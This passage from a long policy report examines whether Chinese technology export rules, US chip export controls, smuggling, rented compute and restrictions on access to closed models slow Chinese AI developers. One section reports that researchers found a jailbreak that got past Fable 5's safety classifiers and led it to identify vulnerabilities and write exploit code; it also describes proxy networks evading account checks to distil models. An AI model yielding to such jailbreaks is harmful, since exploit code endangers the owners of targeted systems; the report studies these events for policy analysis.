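- it ranks among the world's top ten in certain capabilities at the time of export.

Core technology includes the weights, source code and architecture. Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by a Chinese law firm, adds important intermediate versions of the model and methods for training and running it more efficiently. The draft would ban some exports outright, including AI for writing malicious code that can attack critical infrastructure, and models that a company trained on data the state classifies as "core". Foreigners could still use restricted models through an app or an API, but installing one on servers abroad would count as an export.

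The draft exempts technology that is already public, so it would not affect the weights of existing open models. A company would need a licence to publish the weights of a restricted model for the first time, but the ministry promises to grant it automatically and almost immediately. Shivam reports that Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, found it unclear what this would mean in practice. Colville also thought the new paperwork could delay or prevent partnerships with foreign cloud companies.

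This approach applies control just before publication, when it can work. It also gives the government notice of important releases and a procedure that it could later make stricter. Thorbecke's *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* interprets the proposal as a signal that the government can cut off the supply of open models, though it isn't doing so now.

The thresholds would cover different models. K3 has well over two trillion parameters, and Z.ai plans to build GLM-5.5 with about three trillion. But The Business Times reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.4, released in late November, is built on a model with 750 billion. Z.ai says it performs as well as models with two to three trillion. If that is true, a developer could stay below the size limit without giving up much capability. The compute threshold may also miss strong Chinese models, since Epoch AI's estimate for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp is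 about a twenty-sixth of 10^26 operations.

The top-ten test is harder to avoid and stays current as models improve. But a developer may not know during training whether its model will qualify, which may depend on the tests officials use. The ministry also plans to remove technologies from the list once they are no longer advanced, according to its answers to reporters in IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026).

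### Is the list in force?

China does not appear to have adopted the AI list by early December 2026, although a report that month said laws had already been passed. The public could comment on the list until 15 November. Akin still called the list a proposal on 20 November, and the ministry does not seem to have announced a final version since.

Exporters already have to register with the ministry before they transfer or license any of the listed technologies abroad. This requirement took effect immediately, on 16 October, and lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect. Jincheng Tongda & Neal stress that registration is separate from the proposed licences and bans. A company that licenses listed weights to a foreign customer must register now, even though it doesn't yet need a licence under the draft.

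Some of the confusion may come from other Chinese rules issued around the same time. On 30 November the government announced export controls on certain advanced robots, effective 29 December (AP, *What to know as China tightens export controls on advanced robots*). Those rules are final, but they don't cover language models.

So far, registration has not stopped the best-known companies from publishing. Yuyuan Tantian reported on 22 October that DeepSeek and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, had registered and then completed open releases and overseas licensing. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) points out that people abroad were already using DeepSeek's models, so the company was not being allowed into foreign markets for the first time. Two approvals within a week of the announcement are also weak evidence of how officials would treat a model they considered dangerous.

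Developers may already be adapting to the proposed rules. In the weeks after the draft appeared, Alibaba released the newest model in its flagship Qwen series without its weights, and Tencent and Moonshot released models with weaker offensive cyber skills. Ding and Anderson connect these decisions to the proposal, but the companies also had other reasons. Alibaba had kept some Qwen models closed before, and a company can earn more from a model if customers can't run it themselves. Whether withholding the weights delays anyone else depends on how many comparable models remain available.

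## Do chip export controls hold followers back?

Chips are the strongest case for the view that institutions can control frontier AI, because they can't be copied the way a published model can. Chinese developers have far less compute than their American rivals, in large part because of export controls, and the shortage has changed how they design and train models. But smuggled, rented and domestic chips have filled part of the gap, and nobody has measured how many months the controls have delayed Chinese developers.

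### Why compute is a chokepoint

A government can count AI chips as they leave a factory or cross a border, and even outsiders can monitor the data centres that house them. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, a profile of a data centre in Inner Mongolia, estimates the site's capacity partly from satellite images. A chip in one company's data centre is also unavailable to everyone else. According to 80,000 Hours, Amazon expects to run short of computing power for its customers this year and next, so a chip that isn't sold to China is soon sold to someone else, usually an American buyer. While supply is this tight, keeping chips from China also adds to the American stock.

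Very few companies can make these chips or the parts that go into them.

| Step | Who controls it | China's position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon | ASML (Netherlands), the only maker of the most advanced kind | Has only older kinds |
| Other chipmaking tools | Applied Materials, Lam and KLA (United States), Tokyo Electron (Japan) | Still depends partly on foreign tools |
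| Processor manufacturing | TSMC (Taiwan) | SMIC fits about half as many transistors into the same area |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (United States) | Domestic memory of this kind goes into about 16% of Huawei's AI chips |
| Chip design and software | Nvidia, Google and AMD (United States) | Huawei's best chip is about half as fast as Nvidia's H100 of 2022 |
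| Data centres | Five American companies own about 71% of the world's AI compute | About 10% of the compute added since 2022 is in China |

Lithography is probably the hardest step to replace. ASML's best machines use extreme ultraviolet light, whose short wavelength can print very fine patterns in one pass. The American and Dutch governments have blocked sales of these machines to China since 2019. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, has to use the previous generation of machines and build up each fine layer in several passes, so chips take longer to make and more of them have defects. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs*, an analysis from early 2025, points out that this method is proven, because TSMC and Samsung both used it for a time. It cites a press report that SMIC had raised the share of usable chips on its line for Huawei's AI processors from 20% to 40%.

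AI processors also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips beside the processor that supply data fast enough to keep it from sitting idle. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, was only beginning to produce HBM in quantity in 2026. Electricity is less of a problem for China. TIME reports that China has produced more energy than the United States since 2010 and that chips are its bottleneck in AI.

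The United States has power over this supply chain because almost every advanced chip factory uses American tools and software, even though it doesn't own most of the chain. Under its foreign direct product rule, a chip made abroad with American technology can fall under American export law, so Washington can forbid TSMC to make advanced AI chips for Chinese customers. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* relies on this dependence to argue that China will stay behind.

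Washington still needs its allies to cooperate. In October 2022 it made American toolmakers withdraw their service engineers from China's advanced chip factories. Rhodium Group wrote in 2025 that Dutch and Japanese companies could still service machines they had already sold there. The companies argued that if they left, Chinese engineers would take over the work and China would depend even less on foreigners.

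### American chip rules from 2022 to 2026

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began to require a licence to export chips to China if they combined high computing speed with fast links to other chips. It also restricted equipment for making advanced chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, which calculated about as fast as its H100 but exchanged data with other chips more slowly, so exporters didn't need a licence for it.

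A year later BIS closed that loophole with rules that it said would BIS|reinforce the first set.

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) changed the performance measures in its chip export rules and extended the licence requirement to companies headquartered in China wherever they operate, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. BIS had to restate the second change in May 2026, in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). In December 2024, its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) restricted high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and more equipment. Rhodium Group notes that the press had reported the memory controls six months in advance, which gave Huawei time to stockpile.

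The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have extended chip export licensing to the whole world. It would have left 18 close allies almost unrestricted, kept an effective ban on exports to China and other countries under American arms embargoes, and limited how many chips everyone else could buy. The Trump administration never enforced it. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), BIS formally repealed most of the rule only in November 2026.

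Policy on which chips Nvidia could sell to China changed several times. After the H800, Nvidia designed the much slower H20 to comply with the 2023 rules. Washington required a licence for the H20 in April 2025 and relented in July, but Beijing then restricted imports. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for the more powerful H200. The law firm Baker McKenzie lists conditions such as testing in the United States and proof that American customers had enough chips.

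Beijing at first told its companies to hold off on buying. Nvidia still sold $2.4 billion of licensed products from the H200's generation to China in the quarter that ended in October, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. At about $25,000 a chip, that would be roughly 100,000 chips. On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped these shipments, but gave no reason.

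Two days later the rule on remote access took effect. It limits how much computing power data centres can rent to companies with Chinese parents. It also requires a licence for most shipments of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is American. Nvidia still cannot sell its newer Blackwell and Rubin chips to China.

### How much compute does China have?

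Researchers usually count compute in H100-equivalents, dividing a chip's peak speed by that of Nvidia's H100. They disagree about the size of the American advantage, partly because they count different things.

| Source | What it compares | United States to China |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Compute that has ended up in each country since 2022 | about 7 to 1 |
| Parrack | Total AI compute | about 9 to 1 |
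| 80,000 Hours | Total AI compute | about 16 to 1 |
| Epoch AI | Nvidia's and Huawei's output in 2026 | about 25 to 1 |
| 80,000 Hours | AI compute that each country makes | about 50 to 1 |

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives the lowest ratio of US to Chinese compute, about 7. It uses customs records to put 72% of compute in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. 80,000 Hours gives a ratio of 16 but doesn't explain how it got that figure. It may be describing the most recent stock of chips rather than everything since 2022, but without a stated method its ratio deserves less weight. Using 7 instead of 16 in the delay formula shortens every estimate of the catch-up lag by about 30%.

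A chip's location also doesn't reliably show who uses it. A chip that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia doesn't count towards China's total, and an American data centre may serve customers anywhere. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that Washington can't know how China uses compute unless cloud companies have to identify their customers.

The size of individual sites also matters, because a large training run needs many chips that can exchange data quickly. Huawei's Horinger data centre has about 81,000 H100-equivalents, or 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach 141,000 by early 2028. China may have larger sites, but a company using one the size of Horinger could attempt only much smaller training runs than the leading American companies can.

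### Evidence that the controls bind

Black-market prices are good evidence of a shortage, because nobody pays a large premium for chips they can easily buy legally. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) reports that smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. In one case, about 2,000 chips worth around $50 million sold for $103 million. At such prices, a lab with a fixed budget would get only half to two thirds as many chips. The premium probably understates the shortage, since a buyer who can rent the same chips abroad has little reason to pay it.

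Chinese executives also complain about the controls. DeepSeek has named limited access to chips as a serious obstacle. When Washington announced the rule on remote access, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said it "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*. But Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* reports Huawei's claim that Chinese chip firms had largely overcome the restrictions. Companies that want to buy American chips have an interest in saying the controls hurt them, just as Huawei has an interest in playing down their effect.

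Developers' actions are more revealing. In 2025 four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives containing training data, planning to fly home with the finished model. Their company had rented about 300 servers there, and sending the data over the internet could have taken months. In 2026 Chinese firms also bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards and used them for AI. The cards are made for gaming and design and fall just under the export limits. A company that could buy data-centre chips at home would have little reason to do either.

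The shortage also affected the design of DeepSeek's V3 model. Developers have to split a model of that size across many chips, which constantly exchange intermediate results, and the H800's slow links would have left its processors waiting. According to DeepSeek's technical report, its engineers made the chips communicate and calculate at the same time. They reserved 20 of each chip's 132 processing units for moving data and limited how many servers each piece of text could go to. This worked, but it took engineering effort and about 15% of each chip's processing units.

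There is at least one report of a delay. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that DeepSeek had postponed a successor to its R1 model after repeated problems training it on Huawei chips. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia's chips for training and kept Huawei's for running the model.

### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought chips equivalent to about 660,000 H100s into China, roughly a third of the country's AI compute. The 90% interval runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought in about 140,000 chips in 2024.

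Epoch AI reached its figure in two ways. The first method starts with the chips that prosecutors and journalists say went missing on the way to legitimate customers, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI discounted doubtful allegations, then divided by the share of smuggling that investigators probably detect, with a median of 25%. If 130,000 of those chips reached China, for example, the total would be 520,000. The second method multiplies the number of sellers in China's grey market by the number of chips each one sells. The two medians, 530,000 and 700,000, are close, but both depend heavily on guesses. Nobody knows the detection rate, and Epoch AI based its guess partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud.

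Two cases make up most of the alleged total. American prosecutors have charged several employees of the server maker Supermicro with diverting $2.5 billion of servers through a front company, most of them to China. The indictment specifically traces $510 million of servers to China. In the other case, Bloomberg found that the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. If the other 50,000 all went to China, they would account for about a sixth of Epoch AI's central estimate, but Epoch AI considers it possible that none did.

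dpa-AFX's *Neue US-Einschränkungen für Export von KI-Chips* reports that the Commerce Department requested Nvidia's records on Megaspeed in the summer of 2025 and that the Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. Neither department has said that Megaspeed broke the law.

Smaller cases suggest that the trade involves many people. By December 2025 the Justice Department had broken up a network that used false shipping documents to move, or try to move, at least $160 million of Nvidia chips. Quartz's *Restricted Nvidia AI chips worth $1 billion were reportedly smuggled into China* describes the arrest of three people in Singapore over servers worth $390 million. Nvidia's chief executive at the time, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence of diversion, while the Commerce official responsible for export controls told lawmakers, "It's happening." Fortune (2026) reports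 that the export control system relies heavily on companies to check their own customers, although the companies profit from each sale.

Enforcement can close a smuggling route. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, a gap that Epoch AI considers consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggling. After American pressure, Malaysia began requiring permits to export AI chips. China's server imports from Malaysia and Singapore then fell by about 80%, according to 80,000 Hours. The figures don't show whether smugglers moved to other countries or Chinese companies rented more computing power instead, and the network paradigm would predict both.

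### Rented chips

Chinese companies rent chips outside South-East Asia as well. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, uses a cluster in Norway, and Tencent has a deal to rent top chips from the American company Oracle, according to 80,000 Hours.

Nobody outside the cloud companies knows how much US compute China rents from them. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. Even the lower figure is as large as Epoch AI's central estimate for smuggled compute. The upper figure is several times all the compute in China and is hard to believe, but the range is so wide that nobody can say with confidence how short of compute Chinese companies are.

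Developers have probably trained leading Chinese models on some of the rented and smuggled chips. The Indian Express describes a study that found numerical patterns in the published weights of Chinese models, suggesting that the developers used Nvidia's Blackwell chips. If so, the ban on selling Blackwell chips to China didn't keep those developers from using them. The patterns don't show whether the chips were smuggled or rented, and until November 2026 renting was widely thought to be legal.

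BIS now maintains that renting advanced chips to Chinese companies abroad has been illegal since 2023, according to National Law Review. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had earlier advised the opposite about cloud computing in general, reasoning that a provider of computing power ships nothing to the customer. BIS had also asked Congress for a law giving it authority over remote access, which Congress hadn't passed. A company challenging the new rule in court could cite both the earlier advice and the request to Congress.

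The rule's limit is equivalent to about 750 H100 chips, according to a TechCrunch calculation cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). DeepSeek trained V3 in under two months on 2,048 H800s, nearly three times as many chips. The same run on 750 chips would take about five months. The limit would seriously hinder training a much larger model in one place, but would still allow experiments and runs like V3's.

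There is also an exemption for commercial recommender systems, the software that picks videos or products for users. Data centres will have to make sure customers don't use the same chips to train language models. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the limit have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence, so it is too early to see any effect on Chinese models.

### Chinese-made chips

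Huawei is China's most important domestic supplier. Epoch AI expects it to make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025, while Nvidia makes 5.9 million. Because Huawei's chips are much slower, its output would equal 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million.

Even that output depends on foreign parts. Only about 240,000 of the 1.5 million chips will use Chinese HBM. Another 430,000 will use Samsung memory from Huawei's stockpile or smuggled HBM, and 80,000 more will use smuggled memory. The remaining 750,000 are Ascend 950PRs, which use a slower, more plentiful kind of memory. Huawei recommends this chip for the first stage of answering a request, when the model reads the user's text, because that stage needs less memory speed than writing the answer.

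Huawei also appears to have designed its new processors around SMIC's limitations by using smaller dies (pieces of silicon), which are less likely to contain a defect. The main dies in its 2025 chip measured about 665 square millimetres, and many came from TSMC. For the 950, which relies much more on SMIC, Huawei reduced them to about 400 square millimetres. The share of dies without a defect is roughly e^(−D × A), where D is the number of defects per unit of area and A is the area of the die. On a production line where 25% of the larger dies work, about 43% of the smaller ones would.

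Huawei compensates for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its largest system links 384, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack. The gap also looks smaller per dollar. If the 950DT, the version with faster memory, sells for about $20,000, as Epoch AI assumes, it provides as much memory speed per dollar as Nvidia's chips, though only about 30% as much arithmetic. Software remains a weakness. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI described the programming tools for Chinese chips as buggy and unstable, and expected developers to prefer training on Western chips for at least a few years.

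Chinese developers can also train on domestic chips. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips already run popular models and are beginning to train them. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a model with a trillion weights on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines that claim alongside leaked remarks by DeepSeek's founder. If Meituan is right, domestic chips are good enough for a large training run, and the remaining problem is how few China can make.

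### DeepSeek V3 and R1

DeepSeek released V3 in late December 2024 and R1, a reasoning model built on it, the following month. R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's o1, which had appeared four months earlier, and DeepSeek charged about 4% of OpenAI's price. DeepSeek said V3's final training run cost under $6 million.

Many people concluded that efficient methods had made the controls ineffective. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites DeepSeek's R1 as evidence that restrictions on hardware and access aren't enough to prevent the development of highly capable models. A stronger version of the argument is that the chip shortage forced DeepSeek to find efficiencies that American labs had little reason to look for.

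Defenders of the controls reply that the rules never really applied to V3's chips. Nvidia could legally sell H800s to China until October 2023, and the ban that followed couldn't take away chips DeepSeek already had. The $6 million also excluded earlier experiments, salaries and the cost of buying the hardware. Amodei argued at the time that V3 roughly matched American models seven to ten months older, and that its cost was in line with the usual fall in training costs. Rhodium Group points out that labs with more chips can also use DeepSeek's methods.

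The 2022 rule failed to stop V3. It restricted chips with fast links, and DeepSeek's engineers learned to manage with slower ones. But V3 can't show whether banning those chips too would have worked, because that ban came later. DeepSeek's work after the ban is more informative. By CAISI's estimate, its V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier, twice R1's lag behind o1. Evaluators measured the two lags differently, so this is only a hint that the chip shortage eventually slowed DeepSeek. Z.ai worked under the same rules and was only six months behind.

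### What would have happened without the controls?

Nobody can observe how Chinese labs would have done with free access to chips. European developers such as Mistral could buy any Nvidia chip they could afford, and they still haven't overtaken the best Chinese labs, so access to chips isn't enough. But they had less money and fewer engineers than Alibaba or ByteDance, so they are a poor guide to what Chinese labs would have achieved without export controls.

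The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that exports of three million H200 chips in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. Sales on that scale would have more than doubled China's stock, since an H200 counts as about one H100-equivalent and Epoch AI's figures imply that China had nearly two million H100-equivalents in total at the end of 2025. Actual sales were much lower, partly because Beijing discouraged them.

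The ban on the H20 from April to July 2025 is the closest thing to an experiment on chip controls. In the 14 months or so before it, China had imported about 220,000 H100-equivalents of H20s, or around 16,000 a month. During the ban, according to the Financial Times, smugglers sold over $1 billion of AI chips in China. Epoch AI converts this to about 44,000 H100-equivalents, or around 15,000 a month. The black market supplied nearly as much raw computing power a month as the legal H20 trade had. This suggests that buyers switched to smuggled chips, but some of those chips would have reached China without the ban, and nobody knows how many.

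### Do the controls speed up substitution?

Critics argue that controls hurt the United States in the long run, because they give Huawei customers who would otherwise buy from Nvidia. Gomes cites a similar warning from Sastry and colleagues, who expect developers without the best chips to find ways to use larger numbers of weaker ones. Rhodium Group observed in 2025 that American policymakers had come to accept faster Chinese self-reliance as a downside of the controls.

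The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that favours controls, replies that Huawei can't make enough chips to meet even current demand. It also expects Beijing to guarantee buyers for Chinese chips whatever Washington does. Beijing's decisions to restrict the H20 and delay purchases of the H200 support that expectation. China protected its own industry when American chips were available, so offering more of them might not have slowed the switch to Chinese chips much. But years of controls may have convinced Beijing not to rely on American suppliers.

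Neither side has a study that isolates the effect of the controls on Chinese chip production. The effect probably depends on the type of control. Restrictions on finished chips raise demand for Huawei's products and give it money to invest, while restrictions on lithography and memory limit how many chips it can make. As long as the limits on lithography and memory hold, extra demand mostly leads to higher prices and longer waits. If China learned to make good lithography machines and enough high-bandwidth memory, the restrictions on finished chips would have helped to create a competitor.

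Epoch AI doesn't expect that before 2030. It thinks Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028 if Huawei has only Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable HBM as China makes that year, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's. CFR was more pessimistic about Huawei. It wrote that even a hundredfold increase in production by 2027 wouldn't bring Huawei to half of Nvidia's output, but on Epoch AI's figures for 2026, a 13-fold increase would be enough. Both organisations expect Huawei to stay far behind, but the size of their disagreement is a reason not to rely too heavily on either forecast.

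Forecasters have underestimated Chinese chipmakers before. In August 2023 Huawei released a phone with an advanced processor made by SMIC, sooner than many American officials had thought possible. Huawei's production in 2027 will be a better test of export controls than its growth in 2026, because Epoch AI expects the company to have used up its stockpile of foreign memory by then.

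## Can access to closed models be limited, and does intellectual property law protect them?

A lab short of chips can still learn from a better model by asking it questions. The developer can cut off access, and in June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to switch off its two most capable models within hours. Keeping out one group of users while serving everyone else is much harder, because a developer often can't tell who is behind an account. If a rival collects the answers, American law gives the developer few strong claims, and most would be hard to enforce in China.

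### What a developer can and cannot see

A company that hosts its own model decides who gets an account. It can ask people for identity documents and businesses for registration papers, refuse payment cards and internet addresses from certain countries, cap the number of requests, and close an account at any time. It can also inspect prompts and answers, the times they were sent, and customers' payment details and internet addresses. Anthropic began keeping customers' data for 30 days when it launched Fable 5, so that it could investigate abuse. It acknowledged in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that this hurt it with customers.

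Proxy services get around many of these checks. They open large numbers of accounts under false identities and resell access, so the developer sees the reseller's details instead of the user's. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed a lab's requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic closed an account, a new one replaced it. Some traffic came through other companies' cloud platforms.

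Individual requests may also look innocent. Asking for a careful data analysis with every step explained is normal, and it becomes suspicious only when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of coordinated accounts. A developer therefore has to answer many of them before it can recognise the pattern. It also can't see what customers do with the answers.

### The order of 12 June 2026

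Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while only a small group of organisations in Project Glasswing, a cyberdefence programme, could use Mythos 5. Fable's safeguards included classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests for potentially harmful help. Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that got past some of these safeguards, and the government heard about it.

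On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter required a licence before any foreign person, anywhere in the world, could have access to either model. This applied even to Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality in time, so it shut off both models for everyone and kept its other models online.

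Anthropic thought the government had overreacted. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the jailbreak led Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic tested eight other models, and all of them could write the same exploit, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. If that is right, the order didn't keep this particular ability from anyone. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the administration thought Anthropic had failed to respond seriously to the warning.

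Lutnick relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June he let approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 without a licence, but he reserved the right to change the list of organisations at any time. The licence requirement for Fable 5 stayed in place until 30 June, when he withdrew it for both models. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July, but Mythos 5 came back only for an approved set of American organisations.

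By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to future models and provide staff to help test them.

### Is using a model an export?

Commerce gave two legal grounds for the order. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Under a separate regulation, BIS can tell a company it needs a licence when an export might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using these powers to require a licence for every foreigner, whatever their country or purpose.

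Both grounds depend on treating access to a hosted model as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that it is one. When a company in the United States releases controlled technology to a foreigner, the law can treat this as an export to that person's home country, but BIS has interpreted "release" to mean revealing the technology itself. A Fable user sends a prompt and receives an answer but never sees the weights or the code.

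The essay argues that access to a model does not amount to release, even if users can extract the model's abilities through distillation, as Commerce could argue. It compares models to ordinary software, where engineers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that a computer runs, yet the rules don't treat it as a release when a company in the United States gives foreigners that version. Three earlier BIS opinions on cloud computing, from 2009 to 2014, also count against Commerce.

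No court has settled the question. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* describes how Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June and dropped the case after access returned. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July that the letter hadn't needed review by other departments. He also warned that BIS could restrict other developers' models if those developers didn't follow the government's voluntary process for sharing new models before release.

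### What the June episode tested

The government showed that it could cut off access to a hosted model in one evening, if the developer obeys and nobody else has the weights. It may not need a formal order. On the day Lutnick relaxed the controls on Mythos 5, OpenAI said it was releasing its new models to a small group of partners first because the government had asked it to.

Anthropic didn't try to exclude foreigners while still serving everyone else, so the episode didn't test whether a developer can. Checking passports would take time and drive some customers away, but banks make similar checks for every account they open. The episode is also weak evidence about whether restricting access slows Chinese labs. Anthropic already refused customers in China, so the order could only have affected people who were using Fable covertly, and 18 days is short compared with a lag of six or seven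 months.

*Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) argues that an order like this locks American labs' own engineers out of their best models, since up to 70% of technical staff at the leading labs are foreign-born. That overstates the problem, because the export rules don't count citizens or permanent residents as foreign, wherever they were born. Anthropic staff who were neither still lost access to the company's most capable models for two weeks. The paper also argues that the cut-off taught foreign customers not to depend on American models.

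### Who counts as the customer?

A company's nationality is less clear than a person's, which appears in a passport. In July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Google had supplied AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of the Chinese companies Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. The Atlantic Council notes that all three parent companies are on a Pentagon list of firms with likely links to the Chinese military. But the list mainly governs what the Pentagon buys, and no export rule prevented an American developer from selling model access to the subsidiaries.

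The three leading American developers restrict access differently. Anthropic refuses to serve subsidiaries of Chinese companies, wherever they are. OpenAI serves some Chinese-owned companies, but only where it believes it can enforce its protections, which excludes China and Hong Kong. Google allows its services in Singapore and Hong Kong, and relies on usage policies that ban distillation.

Anthropic's rule is the strictest, but it requires reliable information about ownership, and a lab can avoid it by using a reseller with no Chinese shareholders. Google's rule does not block subsidiaries that only want a customer service chatbot, but Google has to catch misuse after it has begun. OpenAI had to do the same in June, when it suspended users linked to Alibaba over suspected distillation. As long as the rules differ, a subsidiary that one company refuses can try another.

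For rented chips, the government has replaced such private choices with a single test based on where the parent company is located. No equivalent test exists for models. The Atlantic Council wants resellers and business customers at every level of the chain to disclose their real owners, which would help against subsidiaries but less against false identities.

### Why a model's answers carry its abilities

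A developer that trains on another model's answers doesn't need that model's weights. Suppose the stronger model, the teacher, gives answer y to prompt x with probability p(y|x), and the weaker one, the student, gives it with probability q(y|x). The student's developer collects the teacher's answers and adjusts the student's weights to reduce the average of −log q(y|x). With many answers, this average approaches

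H(p) + KL(p‖q).

H(p) measures how varied the teacher's answers are, and the student can't change it. KL(p‖q) measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's, and it reaches zero only when they are identical. Training therefore makes the student behave more like the teacher, including in how it breaks a problem into steps, if the teacher's answers show them. This applies only to prompts like the ones in the collection, so the collection's size and variety matter to someone who wants to copy a general-purpose model.

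In January 2025, DeepSeek published results from training a much smaller Alibaba model on about 800,000 examples prepared with its own model, R1. The small model then solved 73% of the problems in a well-known mathematics competition. A model of the same size that DeepSeek instead trained by having it practise on problems solved 47%, even though this took far more computing than copying R1.

The developer of a student model can also use the teacher model to grade the student's attempts or write new practice tasks. Anthropic alleges that Chinese labs used Claude in all these ways. It says DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a rubric and write out the reasoning behind finished responses.

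Copying on this scale is cheap. Anthropic's first public count was 16 million exchanges. If each one produced 1,000 tokens (pieces of words), the total would be 16 billion tokens, about a thousandth of the text used to pre-train DeepSeek's V3. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) lists a price of $25 per million output tokens for Opus 4.8. At that price, the answers would cost around $400,000. Programming sessions can be much longer, so the true cost could be several times higher and still be small next to the cost of a frontier model.

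Anthropic argues that extraction at scale also requires advanced chips, which makes chip controls more important. The calculation above supports this only in part. Training once on 16 billion tokens would take roughly a thousandth of the computing used to pre-train V3. But a lab needs many more chips to build a student model good enough to benefit from that training, and to improve it through practice afterwards.

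### What American developers allege

OpenAI told a House committee on 12 February 2026 that DeepSeek had used distillation to free-ride on American labs, according to Asia Times. Anthropic published its own accusations 11 days later and has since added to them.

| Date in 2026 | Companies accused | Exchanges with Claude that Anthropic alleges |
|---|---|---|
| February | DeepSeek | over 150,000 |
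| February | Moonshot | over 3.4 million |
| February | MiniMax | over 13 million |
| June | Alibaba | nearly 29 million |
| September | Several, including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai | nearly 200 million |

The September figure, which The Business Times reports, may include some of the earlier ones. The US government took up the accusations in the spring. TechRadar's *Extraction and distillation* describes a State Department cable that named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax.

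Anthropic says it traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers and matched details of the Moonshot traffic to the public profiles of senior staff. It says it caught MiniMax while the company was still training a model, and that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new version of Claude within 24 hours of its release. The claims are specific, and Anthropic says industry partners confirmed some of them. But it hasn't published the underlying records, it competes with the companies it accuses, and it wants tighter chip controls.

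The counts also measure how many requests the labs made, not how much they gained from them. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are too few to account for much of a frontier model's ability, although they could have helped with a particular skill. MiniMax allegedly made about 90 times as many requests but did not overtake DeepSeek as a result.

### Kimi K3 and the Treasury's investigation

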